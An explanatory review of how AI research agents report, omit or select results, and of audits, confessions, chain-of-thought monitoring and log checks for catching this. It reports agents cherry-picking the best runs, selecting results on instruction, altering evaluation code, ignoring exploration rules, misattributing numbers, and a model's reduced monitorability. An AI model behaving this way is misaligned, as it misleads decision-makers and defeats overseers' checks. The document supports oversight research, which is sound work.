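The stated belief changed some of the agents' methods but barely changed their estimates, and the small rise in supportive conclusions could easily be chance. The instruction to select greatly changed Claude Code's conclusions but had little effect on Codex's. Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its conclusions did. The share of estimates that were significant in the hypothesised direction rose from 19% to 26%, which is within the range of chance.

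Claude Code could find support for the hypothesis without changing its estimates. Under the neutral prompt, it ran an average of 53 analyses per project, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. About ten of those 53 found a significant effect in the hypothesised direction, so a favourable result was nearly always available. Running many analyses can therefore make it easier to write a selective conclusion, although it also gives an honest reader more information.

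Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's conclusions mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated what would count as support, such as significant negative effects on at least four of six survey questions. Under the instruction to select, only eight did, and at least ten of the other 12 runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

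This explanation seems incomplete. Since 18 runs supported the hypothesis in total, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported it. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. So a written rule did little to stop runs from supporting the hypothesis once the prompt asked for a particular answer. In one run, the test that Claude Code's own plan required gave a non-significant result, and Claude Code used a looser test instead. It acknowledged that the conclusion depended on this choice.

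An agent that selects results because the user told it to is obeying the user, but it misleads people who read the conclusion without having seen the prompt. At the company, these might be the managers who decide which method to adopt. They would need both the prompt and the report to judge what the agent did.

It isn't clear which hints in a prompt influence agents and which are harmless. A companion study by Alizadeh et al. on reproducing published research found that subtle changes in how a prompt is framed can also push agents towards searching for confirmation. Neither study shows how much a request for honest reporting would help. None of the three prompts in the immigration experiment included one, so it is unclear whether adding "report every analysis, including those that contradict the hypothesis" would have cancelled the instruction to select.

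### Repeating the analysis on other data

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) separates an analyst's ability to find the truth from the integrity to report it. Better models may be more able to find the truth without being more honest in reporting it. But some checks on selective analysis don't depend on the agent's integrity.

Coding agents make it easy to try many analyses. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), Shin therefore lets an agent search and then evaluates the result on data held back until the search is over, much like a properly used test set. However many analyses the agent tried, it could not have chosen one to fit data it hadn't seen.

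*Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes a correction for cases where the agent has already seen all the data. An agent, unlike a human researcher, can be reset and run again on resampled versions of the data. Researchers can then estimate how often it picks a particular analysis because the result looks favourable, and adjust the reported p-value accordingly.

In a cruder version, the company could take the test conversations from the untreated model and one treated model, shuffle the labels showing which model produced each, and ask a fresh copy of the agent to analyse them. Since the labels are random, about five in 100 such analyses should find a significant difference at the 5% level. If the agent reports a significant difference in 30 of the 100, it is searching for significance, and the company should be equally suspicious of the agent's original result.

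This test doesn't require a log, but it covers only the analysis of existing data. It wouldn't show that the agent had trained three other models and left out their results.

### Training a model to confess

The company could also ask the agent what it left out, but an agent trained to write impressive reports may have learned to give a reassuring answer.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model's answer and its confession separately. After the model answers a request, another message asks it to confess. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores only the confession, for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects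 the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalised in training for admitting that it broke an instruction.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the numbers 12 and 18 after its sentences, although the sentences weren't those lengths. In its confession, it said it hadn't met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess was 4.4%. Read literally, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. The model would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

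In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge, which the model could fool, to grade both the answers and the confessions. During training, the answers scored higher with the weak judge but became less accurate according to a stronger one. The confessions, however, became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a model can usually give a truthful account, supported by evidence, more easily than it can invent a consistent false one.

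This explanation may not apply to omissions. An agent that falsely claims to have tested twelve methods has to invent details, but it can leave a failed test out of its confession without inventing anything. The reward model could detect the omission only if its input included the log or other evidence of the test.

OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept, and its tests didn't cover missing research results. It also found that almost all the unconfessed violations resulted from ambiguous instructions or the model's failure to detect its own mistake. This suggests little deliberate deception, but confessions may still miss omitted results, because many omissions may be mistakes of this kind. If Agent Laboratory reports one measure because the instructions listed it first, it may not detect that it has left anything out.

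### What an agent could confess

If the company asks its agent for a confession, the agent should be able to admit that it tested only five of the twelve methods the company asked about, because it can compare its work with the list. It should also be able to admit that it dropped three results, provided it still has access to them and recognizes that it dropped them.

This is less certain in a system made of several components. In AI Scientist v2, one step selects among experiments before the system writes its paper. If the model that writes the paper receives only the chosen experiment, its answer that it reported everything it was given would be true. The company would have to question the component that made the selection, or give the complete log to the model that is asked to confess.

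An agent can report an idea it discarded only if it still has some record of having considered it. If the agent never thought of the thirteenth method, even an honest confession would leave that method out. The confession might still be useful if the agent admitted that it hadn't looked beyond the list, since the company would then know to search elsewhere.

Asking "what else could you have tried?" might also lead the agent to think of the thirteenth method for the first time, in which case its answer wouldn't show that it had hidden anything. If the company only wants the best method, it may as well ask, because it doesn't matter much whether the agent hid the method or just thought of it.

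### What recorded reasoning can show

An agent's recorded reasoning, or chain of thought, can preserve ideas left out of the report, such as the line dismissing seven methods as too expensive. It can also show that an agent knew it was doing something wrong. *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, a course project on agents facing tasks they couldn't complete honestly, found that the agents often acknowledged taking a dishonest shortcut. A monitoring model could be more effective when it read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

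An admission in an agent's recorded reasoning is useful evidence, but the lack of one proves much less, because agents don't record every idea they drop. The steps they do record can also be misleading. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes findings that models can reason correctly and still answer wrongly, or the reverse. Models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still get right answers.

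The more often the agent records the ideas it drops, the more the company can learn from a chain of thought that mentions none. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent considered and dropped a good method. A chain of thought that doesn't mention one lowers that chance to about 17% if the agent records 80% of such ideas, but only to about 38% if it records 40%.

Recorded reasoning may be getting less informative. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) for the new GPT-6 Astra that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can better control its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Its system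 card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI got most of its evidence by telling Astra to evade monitoring, so the evidence doesn't show that Astra hides its reasoning in normal use. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text. Still, when models have been told to underperform on research tasks, their underperformance has sometimes gone unnoticed.

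Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, a design that runs information through the same layers of the network repeatedly and can do more of its computation without producing text. Some outside experts worry more that other companies will extend the technique until people can't read a model's reasoning at all (Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

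Confessions might make up for some of this loss, because OpenAI found that they still worked when the model had answered without any chain of thought. But those results came from a version of GPT-5 Thinking, and a model with more control over what it writes in its reasoning might also have more control over what it confesses.

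## Audits of the logs and files AI research agents leave behind

Confessions and recorded reasoning are an agent's own account of its work, and some models can control what they write in them. The agent's experiments also leave code, result files and job records, which an auditor can compare with the finished paper.

### The best of many near-identical runs

In October 2026, Owen published InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI of whether agents can automate AI research and development. According to the summary in *Beyond fabrication*, the agents did many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that fell outside the task's scope.

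Reporting the best run for each dataset separately inflates an average score more than choosing one run for all datasets. Suppose an agent runs the same method ten times on nine datasets, and the scores on each dataset vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten scores on each dataset will be about 1.54 points too high on average, so the agent's overall average will be too high by the same amount. If the agent had to pick one run for all nine datasets, the inflation would be only about 0.51 points, because much of the luck would cancel out. The best scores also come from different runs, so it may be that no single trained model achieved all of them.

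The discarded runs are unreported findings, and the transcripts make leaving them out harder to excuse than Agent Laboratory's tendency to report whichever measure came first. But the agents' awareness of what they were doing doesn't prove that they meant to mislead anyone. Machine learning researchers often run a method several times and keep the best version, and an agent could have learned to regard this as ordinary tuning.

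### Fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on research problems with no known answer. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, a direction to pursue, and the conditions for a successful follow-up. It then had to submit a paper, the code and the logs. About half of the directions were exploratory, such as finding where a method fails, so the agent had to work out which experiments would answer the question.

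The instructions also told the agents what conduct the graders would check, such as whether every number in the paper traced to an entry in the logs. GPT-6 Astra inspected the files and graded each submission for integrity, completeness and whether it met the scientist's standard. None of the 135 submissions passed all three checks, and only 21 passed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of those 21, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. No submission from the other six agents passed the integrity check.

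A submission fails this check if it gets even one of its roughly 18 integrity questions wrong. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each question would pass all 18 only about 15% of the time. Opus 5.5 passed 90% of its questions but only four of its 15 submissions. The 114 failures therefore shouldn't be taken as a count of fraudulent papers.

*Beyond fabrication* breaks the failures down by type:

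| What the question checked | Share of questions failed |
|---|---|
| Whether the paper's description matches the code | 52% |
| Whether the numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| Whether the paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| Whether the agent followed the method it had stated in advance | 27% |
| Whether the agent did the work it claims to have done | 26% |
| Whether the comparison with a baseline is honest | 8% |
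| Whether the agent reported results selectively | 5% |
| Whether the agent typed results directly into the code | 1% |

Many of the mismatches were small. One paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten random seeds when the agent had used nine.

Selective reporting looks rare in this table, but it was central to what Owen found. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since an agent has less reason to pick its best score when it is exploring where a method fails. The judge may also have missed cases. It can find a mismatch by checking a sentence in the paper against the evidence, but no sentence points it to a result that the paper leaves out. The failure rates can't show which explanation is right.

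Lee and colleagues also noticed that agents often reduced the scope of their projects. An agent that did half of the work and claimed to have done all of it should fail the integrity check. But if an agent wrote an accurate paper about only the half it had done, every sentence could match the files. The judge would then notice the missing half only if the scientist's conditions required it. Those conditions work as a reference set, but they cover only what the scientist thought of before the project began.

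### Real numbers in the wrong place

For *Beyond fabrication*, researchers checked 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors, and traced 158 to the right result. The other 53 had no proper support, but 47 of these appeared somewhere in the agent's files, where they belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were of this kind.

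*Beyond fabrication* concludes that agents more often attach real numbers to the wrong results than invent numbers. In one case, an agent reported the standard deviation of one experiment as the average error of another. In a second case, an agent credited its new method with the score of the method it was trying to beat.

The 81% figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that an invented one would usually match something. When the researchers slightly altered the numbers in the papers, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry in the files, about the same share as for the unsupported numbers (47 of 53). The altered values may have matched more often than purely invented numbers would, because they were close to real ones. Better evidence is that most of the matches make sense as mistakes, as the two examples above do. A few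 don't, such as a multiplier of 1.57 that matched a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

For the same reason, searching the files for a reported number is a poor test. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. So the researchers built a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around matching numbers in the files. It then repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly altered values, and accepts the reported number only if it fits better than all of them.

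Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 were correctly sourced. However, it certified only about a third of the numbers it should have, and most of those it couldn't certify were correctly sourced. A language model given the same evidence as the human checkers recognised nearly all of the correctly sourced numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the program. When the program and the model agreed on numbers the researchers hadn't used to tune the program, they were right 51 times out of 52.

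The researchers had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Each judge was very consistent when it graded the same submission more than once, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Nobody determined which judge was right on the questions they disagreed on, so the figure of 21 out of 135 depends partly on the choice of judge.

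GPT-6 Astra was both the official judge and the agent with the best results, so it might have favoured its own work. The second judge also found the fewest faults in submissions from OpenAI's models, which is somewhat reassuring. Compared with the first judge, the second was most lenient towards models from its own developer, Anthropic, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Starting from the files

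*Beyond fabrication* reports, among other errors, a case in which an agent presented a single run's result as the average of three. A checker could catch this because the agent had described the number as an average. If the agent had written that it came from one run, the number would have matched its source, and nothing in the agent's paper would have revealed the other two runs.

These audits mostly start with the agent's claims in the paper and look for evidence in the files, so they can find false claims but usually can't find omissions. To find omissions, an auditor has to start with the results in the files and check whether each one appears in the paper. Financial auditors check in both directions. They compare recorded sales with delivery notes to find sales that never happened, and supplier invoices with the accounts to find debts the company left out.

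A number in the paper with no source in the files suggests that something is wrong. The reverse audit, which looks for results in the files that the paper omits, is harder because a project can produce thousands of numbers and most omissions are harmless. Auditors therefore do better to count runs than numbers, and then work out why the agent left out each unreported run.

Large projects are especially hard to audit. The program from *Beyond fabrication* couldn't finish checking 33 of the 135 submissions, mostly because their files were too large. These submissions may well have the most unreported runs.

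Outsiders often can't attempt a reverse audit because they lack the execution traces that show what a system did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that code, which shows only what a system could do, was available for 83% of them. The random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%.

### An invented example with 48 runs

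Suppose the company asks its agent to confirm that the winning method really lowers the deception rate to 12% before adopting it. The agent's report gives the average of nine training runs, which is again 12%. The log contains 48 runs, and an auditor sorts them as follows:

| Type of run | Number | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 9 | Average deception rate of 12% |
| Debugging | 22 | 15 crashed, and 7 finished but had a faulty scoring script |
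| Repeats with the same settings | 11 | Average deception rate of 15% |
| Tests on long conversations | 6 | Average deception rate of 24%, compared with 20% for the untreated model |

The 15 crashed runs are easy to dismiss because they produced no score. The seven runs with the faulty script did produce scores, so the auditor should check when the agent decided the script was faulty. An agent that looks for bugs only after a disappointing result will throw out bad results and keep good ones, even if every bug it finds is real. The auditor can also check whether any of the nine reported runs used the same script.

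The 11 repeats tested nothing new, but including them raises the average over all 20 runs to about 13.7%, and the method no longer clearly beats its closest rival, at 14%. The auditor can also check how the agent chose which runs to report. If the nine it reported had the nine lowest rates of the 20, the chance of that without any selection would be one in 167,960. If the agent reported the first nine and later ran 11 more, selection is a less likely explanation, but the company would still want the new average.

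The six tests on long conversations suggest that the method makes the model more deceptive in such conversations. This finding might reverse the company's decision, but the report never mentions conversation length. Every statement in the report is true and traces to the right file, so checking each one against the files would reveal no problem.

An auditor who can't examine every run could take a random sample. If the auditor reads ten of the 39 unreported runs, the auditor has an 85% chance of finding at least one of the six important ones. But if only one run were important, the chance would be 26%.

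### Who decides what matters

The six tests matter much more if a company's customers have long conversations with its model than if the model only answers one question per conversation. The log doesn't show how the company plans to use the model, so a reader can't tell from it how much the tests matter.

The agent usually decides which runs are important by choosing what to put in its report, and that choice is what the auditor is trying to check. The company knows its own plans better than the agent does, but it may not understand the research well enough to recognize an important run.

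The company could give the decision to a second model and tell it what the company intends to do, though this might be unreliable. The two judges in *Into the Unknown* agreed on 81% of the integrity questions, but both passed most questions, so they would have agreed on many of them by chance. They scored 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of those questions were about whether a paper matched its files, which is probably easier to judge than whether a missing result would change somebody's decision.

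It's also hard to judge whether a system's developers have disclosed how it selects results. When Ding and colleagues had a second person classify some of the same systems, the two people agreed less often on this than on which files the developers had released.

The company could instead write a rule before the project starts. For example, it could require the agent to report every finished run that used new conditions or differed from the main result by more than two percentage points. A program could apply this rule, and it would catch the six tests. The scientists in *Into the Unknown* similarly set their conditions in advance, making 112 edits to first drafts written by an AI agent. But rules written in advance can miss surprises, which may be the results a company most needs to hear about.

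Much of the problem goes away if the agent has to account for every run without describing each one in full. Clinical trial reports often include a diagram showing how many patients joined the trial, how many dropped out and why. The company's agent could write that it made 48 runs, of which 22 were for debugging, 11 were repeats averaging 15%, and six tested long conversations and averaged 24%. That takes one sentence, and the company can then ask about anything that looks important. The agent still chooses the categories, but an auditor can check them against the log.

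### What makes a log complete

This accounting is useful only if the log contains all 48 runs. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents themselves submitted the logs with their papers. Lee and colleagues released each agent's working folder as the judge saw it and, for some agents, a full record of their actions. If an agent had overwritten a result file, the folder would no longer contain the old result, but the record of its actions might still show that it had run the experiment.

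The safest records come from a system that the agent can't alter. Tampering is a real concern, since *Beyond fabrication* cites a study in which agents altered evaluation code when they had the opportunity. The software that assigns computing jobs to processors, for example, can record when each job started, what code it ran and how it ended. This is ordinary technology, but *Beyond fabrication* used only the released files, so it doesn't show how many missing runs job records would have revealed.

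#### Comparing computing time with reported runs

Even without a detailed log, the company can compare the computing time it paid for with the time the reported runs needed. Suppose each full training run in the invented example takes six hours, and the crashed runs used five hours in total. The nine reported runs account for 54 hours, but the bill shows 203. The remaining 149 hours would be enough for 24 more full runs, so the company would know to ask about them.

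This works best for expensive experiments. If the agent had tested models it had already trained on long conversations, the six tests might have taken only a few minutes, and nobody would notice them on the bill. An agent could also run several small experiments inside one job. Even when the comparison shows that something is missing, it can't show what the agent found.

In *Into the Unknown*, submissions that took longer tended to have more integrity failures, but *Beyond fabrication* found that this relationship disappeared after controlling for the agent and the problem. A long project therefore isn't suspicious in itself, and the company should look for hours that no reported run accounts for, not just a large bill.

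#### Registering runs before they start

The company could also have its system block each job until the agent has recorded the job's purpose, settings and main measure. This would be a form of preregistration that the agent couldn't forget. It would have helped most with the seven runs that had the faulty script. If the agent had registered them as proper tests before it saw their scores, it couldn't have quietly reclassified them as debugging.

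An agent could still register every job as debugging and later report the results of the successful ones. The auditor could at least see this, because the reported results would come from jobs registered as debugging. Vague entries such as "explore settings" would be harder to deal with.

*Into the Unknown* provides some indirect evidence about registration. Its judge checked whether agents had followed the methods they stated in advance, and the agents failed 27% of these checks. Writing down a plan didn't make all the agents follow it, but it gave the judge something to compare with what they did. The checks covered only methods and did not test a system that registers each run before it starts.

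#### Linking claims to runs

Auditing would be much easier if each result in a paper linked to the run that produced it. Yin and colleagues (2026) propose that scientific agents produce records linking each event to the files it created and the claims it supports. They also outline a program that would compare the numbers in a paper with the experiment logs, but according to *Beyond fabrication*, they didn't build or test it.

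The program in *Beyond fabrication* already exists and works on ordinary files, so agents don't have to produce special records. But it has to guess which result a number in the paper refers to, and the researchers tested it in only one direction, from the paper to the files. With reliable links, an auditor could run the check in either direction. An auditor working from the files to the paper could start with a list of the runs that no claim links to.

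Ding and colleagues mention ScientistOne, a system designed to leave an explicit trail of evidence for its claims. *Beyond fabrication* suggests a simpler measure, in which agents insert numbers into their papers directly from the result files instead of retyping them. That should prevent most misattributed numbers, but it wouldn't stop an agent from omitting a result.

#### Giving someone a reason to report failures

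In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) propose markets in which agents and people trade scientific data, with a way of valuing negative results. They expect AI systems to make new hypotheses almost free, so that the cost of testing them becomes the main constraint on research. A record of what has already failed can then save other researchers a lot of money.

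Paying for negative results would give an agent a reason to report the six tests on long conversations. It might also encourage agents to run cheap experiments that are bound to fail, so the buyer would need a way to tell useful failures from worthless ones. Tomašev and colleagues propose such a market but haven't shown that it would work.

### What a complete log can't show

If the agent never thought of the thirteenth method, an auditor with a perfect log could account for all 48 runs and every hour of computing time and still not learn that the method exists.

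Some older automated research systems are easier to audit. Ding and colleagues describe automated machine learning systems that search a limited, predefined set of designs, so anyone can compare that set with the log and list the designs the system never tried. They also describe early "robot scientists", which recorded their hypotheses in machine-readable form. A modern research agent can propose almost anything, so there is no fixed set of designs to compare with its log.

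A log can still narrow down how an agent missed something. The agents in *Into the Unknown* could search the internet, and a full record of their actions would include the pages they opened. Once someone else has told the company about the thirteenth method, it can check whether its agent opened a paper describing it. If so, the agent came across the method and may have dropped it. If not, the agent may never have known about the method, although it could have learned of it in training.

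## Comparisons of what agents explored with what others found worth exploring

The thirteenth method isn't in the company's log, so the company can learn of it only from somebody who searched separately. Several teams have compared what AI agents chose to explore with what people chose on the same or similar questions. They use the people's work as the reference set, which is never complete but doesn't depend on what the agent thought of.

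### Two questions with unpublished answers

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation, using the central questions of two machine learning papers that had been submitted to a conference but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and its authors graded the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question, so they are well placed to notice a direction the agent missed.

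One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data has changed too much for a model that makes predictions from tables. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional GPU credit and access to the open web. The authors helped set these budgets and worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

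The agents fixed their own computing problems and ran hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The problem was how quickly the agents abandoned their first ideas, which the authors found reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours.

The personas agent had planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. It ran a quick test of the first, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests. It had more than 100 hours left but, instead of trying a fundamentally different approach, wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

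Kirgis and colleagues had seen this in pilot runs and tried to prevent it. They told the agents to spend a minimum amount of time exploring, and blocked them from writing the paper for the first 48 hours unless another agent judged the exploration sufficient. The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time early on but later ignored them. The agents also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Their AI reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

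Much of what these agents missed therefore consists of ideas they tried and then discarded. Anyone could see from the logs that an agent had dropped six approaches in 14 hours, but it took people who knew the research question to judge that its tests were too weak to justify dropping them. Only the approaches it might have tried next count as untried directions.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had no option to admit failure, which may have pushed them towards papers about negative results. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI research will soon run away from human control.

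### Honest reports of narrow searches

Kirgis and colleagues also read the logs and all the code the agents had saved. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more appealing conclusion. The agents began with claims that would have been easy to promote and dropped them when the experiments failed. Before the runs, seven of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick results or keep trying analyses until one came out significant. Five times, a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result, and each time the main agent caught the error before the final draft.

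The agents in InnovationEval behaved very differently from these agents, reporting the best of many near-identical runs. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since InnovationEval's agents were trying to raise scores, while these agents had an open question and a critical reviewer.

An agent can report every experiment honestly and still draw an unsound conclusion. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who graded the papers, called it "a huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to the claim that no signal could work. Whether that claim is true depends on all the approaches the agent never tried.

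Suppose there is a 50% chance that exactly one of ten approaches works. An agent tries six of the ten, and its tests are so small that each has a 50% chance of missing an approach that works. If a working approach exists, the agent has only a 30% chance of finding it. Six failures therefore lower the chance that one exists from 50% to about 41%. The agent could accurately report that six approaches failed in small tests, but that report would be nearly useless, and concluding that nothing works would be badly overconfident.

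Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was close to reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing what the task intended. Kirgis and colleagues disagree, because they reserve the term for a paper that deceives the grader. The label might not matter much to the company, because a search cut short is a poor basis for a decision even if the agent reports it honestly. An honest report at least lets the company see that the search was short.

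### 936 agents and the papers people post

In a larger study described by Times Higher Education, 936 AI agents worked for 12 weeks in laboratories run by people. The people chose broad themes, such as how to train language models after their initial training, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. The agents exchanged 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms and published 936 studies, typically one per agent.

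The study compared the agents' work with recent preprints by people, without revealing which were which. The agents' work scored higher for rigour, clarity, reproducible detail and how well the claims matched the evidence, but lower for novelty and significance. The agents covered a similar range of topics, but only 20% of their studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human papers.

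The agents' reporting looks fairly honest. In some of the groups they formed, agents commonly retracted mistaken claims before publication and would "acknowledge negative findings as often as positive ones". The social scientists Franco and colleagues studied did much worse, leaving most of their null results unwritten. But these habits describe only some of the groups, not all 936 studies. Agents also frequently overstated null findings when reviewers saw only the manuscript, which is the fault Nguyen objected to.

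Language models gave the lower scores for novelty and significance, which the paper calls "text-based LLM ratings". A model that reads only the text may reward a paper for sounding new. In the agents' own journal, running the code and data exposed flaws that text-only AI reviewers had missed. Times Higher Education doesn't report who decided which papers introduced something new, so the 20% and 89% deserve some caution too.

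The comparison is also uneven because nearly every agent published what it had worked on, whereas people post only some of their projects and may drop the dull ones. This probably explains part of the gap, but it can't plausibly explain most of it. If only 20% of human projects introduced something new, the same share as for the agents, and people posted all of those, they would have to drop about 97% of their other projects for 89% of the posted papers to contain something new.

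Without human direction, the agents clustered around small, freely available models and slight variations on existing benchmarks. Such projects are cheap to run and likely to finish, so an agent that expects to publish one study might sensibly prefer them. If the agents chose these projects because they were safe, the 20% doesn't measure how many new ideas they could have had.

### Ideas that stay close to home

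*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) lists as one known limit of such systems that research agents have "explored a narrower range of questions than people do". *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) measured this narrowing across 12 scientific fields.

Tang and Yang gave an AI system five related papers and asked it for a new research idea, then repeated this with different papers, five ways of organising the system and five language models. This produced 219,655 usable ideas in 155 research areas. They then used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists shows roughly how different the texts are.

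| | AI-generated ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two ideas or papers in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The human papers are the starting papers in the first row and later papers that cite at least one starting paper in the other two rows. The ideas were more alike than the human papers were in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics.

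Each measure has weaknesses. Ideas written by language models may have similar lists of numbers partly because they share a style. A later human paper may cite one of the starting papers only in passing and be about something else entirely, while every AI-generated idea started from all five. The keyword measure avoids the problem of style, but it scores ideas by how well they match what people did next, so an agent would get no credit for proposing an excellent direction that nobody took up.

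More capable models didn't obviously explore more widely. GPT-5.4, probably the strongest of the five, had the largest shortfall in breadth, scoring 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers. Asking for originality had mixed results. Agent Laboratory's prompts call for ideas that are "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were the furthest from the starting papers, at 0.382, but also the most like one another, at 0.541. The prompt may have led to many similar ideas, although other differences between the systems could explain this.

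Tang and Yang's systems proposed ideas without testing them, and four of the five models were fairly small. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date. In their own experiment, they gave groups of newer agents a description of a field but no scientific ideas, and within weeks the agents produced more results than the two researchers could review. This shows that agents can keep finding things to work on, but Gusev and Bernal Neira haven't yet established how much of the output is new.

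### When a narrow search does well

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a job much like the company's in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a paper from an Anthropic fellowship programme. Each team of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce one of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in a small language model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. A separate program then measured how much of the gap the method had closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

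Twenty-eight people, each with at least a year's experience of AI safety research and a paper on the relevant problem, contributed 30 ideas for comparison with the agents' methods. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and contributors had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven problems, the agents' best method beat the best human idea.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents tried one method after another. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150, so luck inflates it, just as luck makes the lowest of the company's five deception rates look better than it should.

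They also tested whether agents would get better results by starting from a human idea. In 30 runs, the agents started from one human proposal, which they had to implement faithfully and try to improve, but could abandon if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, they chose their own direction. The two sets of runs reached similar scores, so having a person choose the starting point didn't help. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents read the same survey of earlier research.

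In another test, on a model that was too easily tricked into harmful answers, some teams received five different human ideas, one for each agent. Their early methods were about as varied as if they had been split evenly among nearly four of the eight known families of method, compared with nearly three for teams that shared one idea. This difference had disappeared after about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run every kind of team concentrated on little more than one family. The five ideas didn't improve the final score either.

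Across the main runs, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic technique, and 95% of the methods for reducing power-seeking shared a different one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each problem. On two problems, though, the agents switched techniques when a different one scored better. The score kept rising while the variety of methods declined slightly.

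So the agents' narrow exploration seems to have hurt their results little on these tasks, though nobody knows what the neglected families would have achieved with the same effort. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent drew up the list of families from published research, so a kind of method that nobody had published would not show up as a gap.

These agents had a reliable score after every attempt, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide whether an approach was failing or needed a better test. Even a reliable score guides the search only towards what it measures. One team of agents worked on a benchmark for resisting hidden instructions, and its best method closed 71% of the gap. On two related benchmarks that the team hadn't used, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

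### Estimating how much nobody has found

All these comparisons reveal directions that somebody found. The company might also want to know how many directions nobody has found, which it can roughly estimate from two independent searches.

Suppose the company's agent lists 30 promising directions, and a second searcher, who hasn't seen the list, finds 24. They have 18 in common. The second searcher found 18 of the agent's 30, or 60%. If that searcher is equally good at finding the directions the agent missed, then 24 is 60% of the total, and the total is

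30 × 24 / 18 = 40

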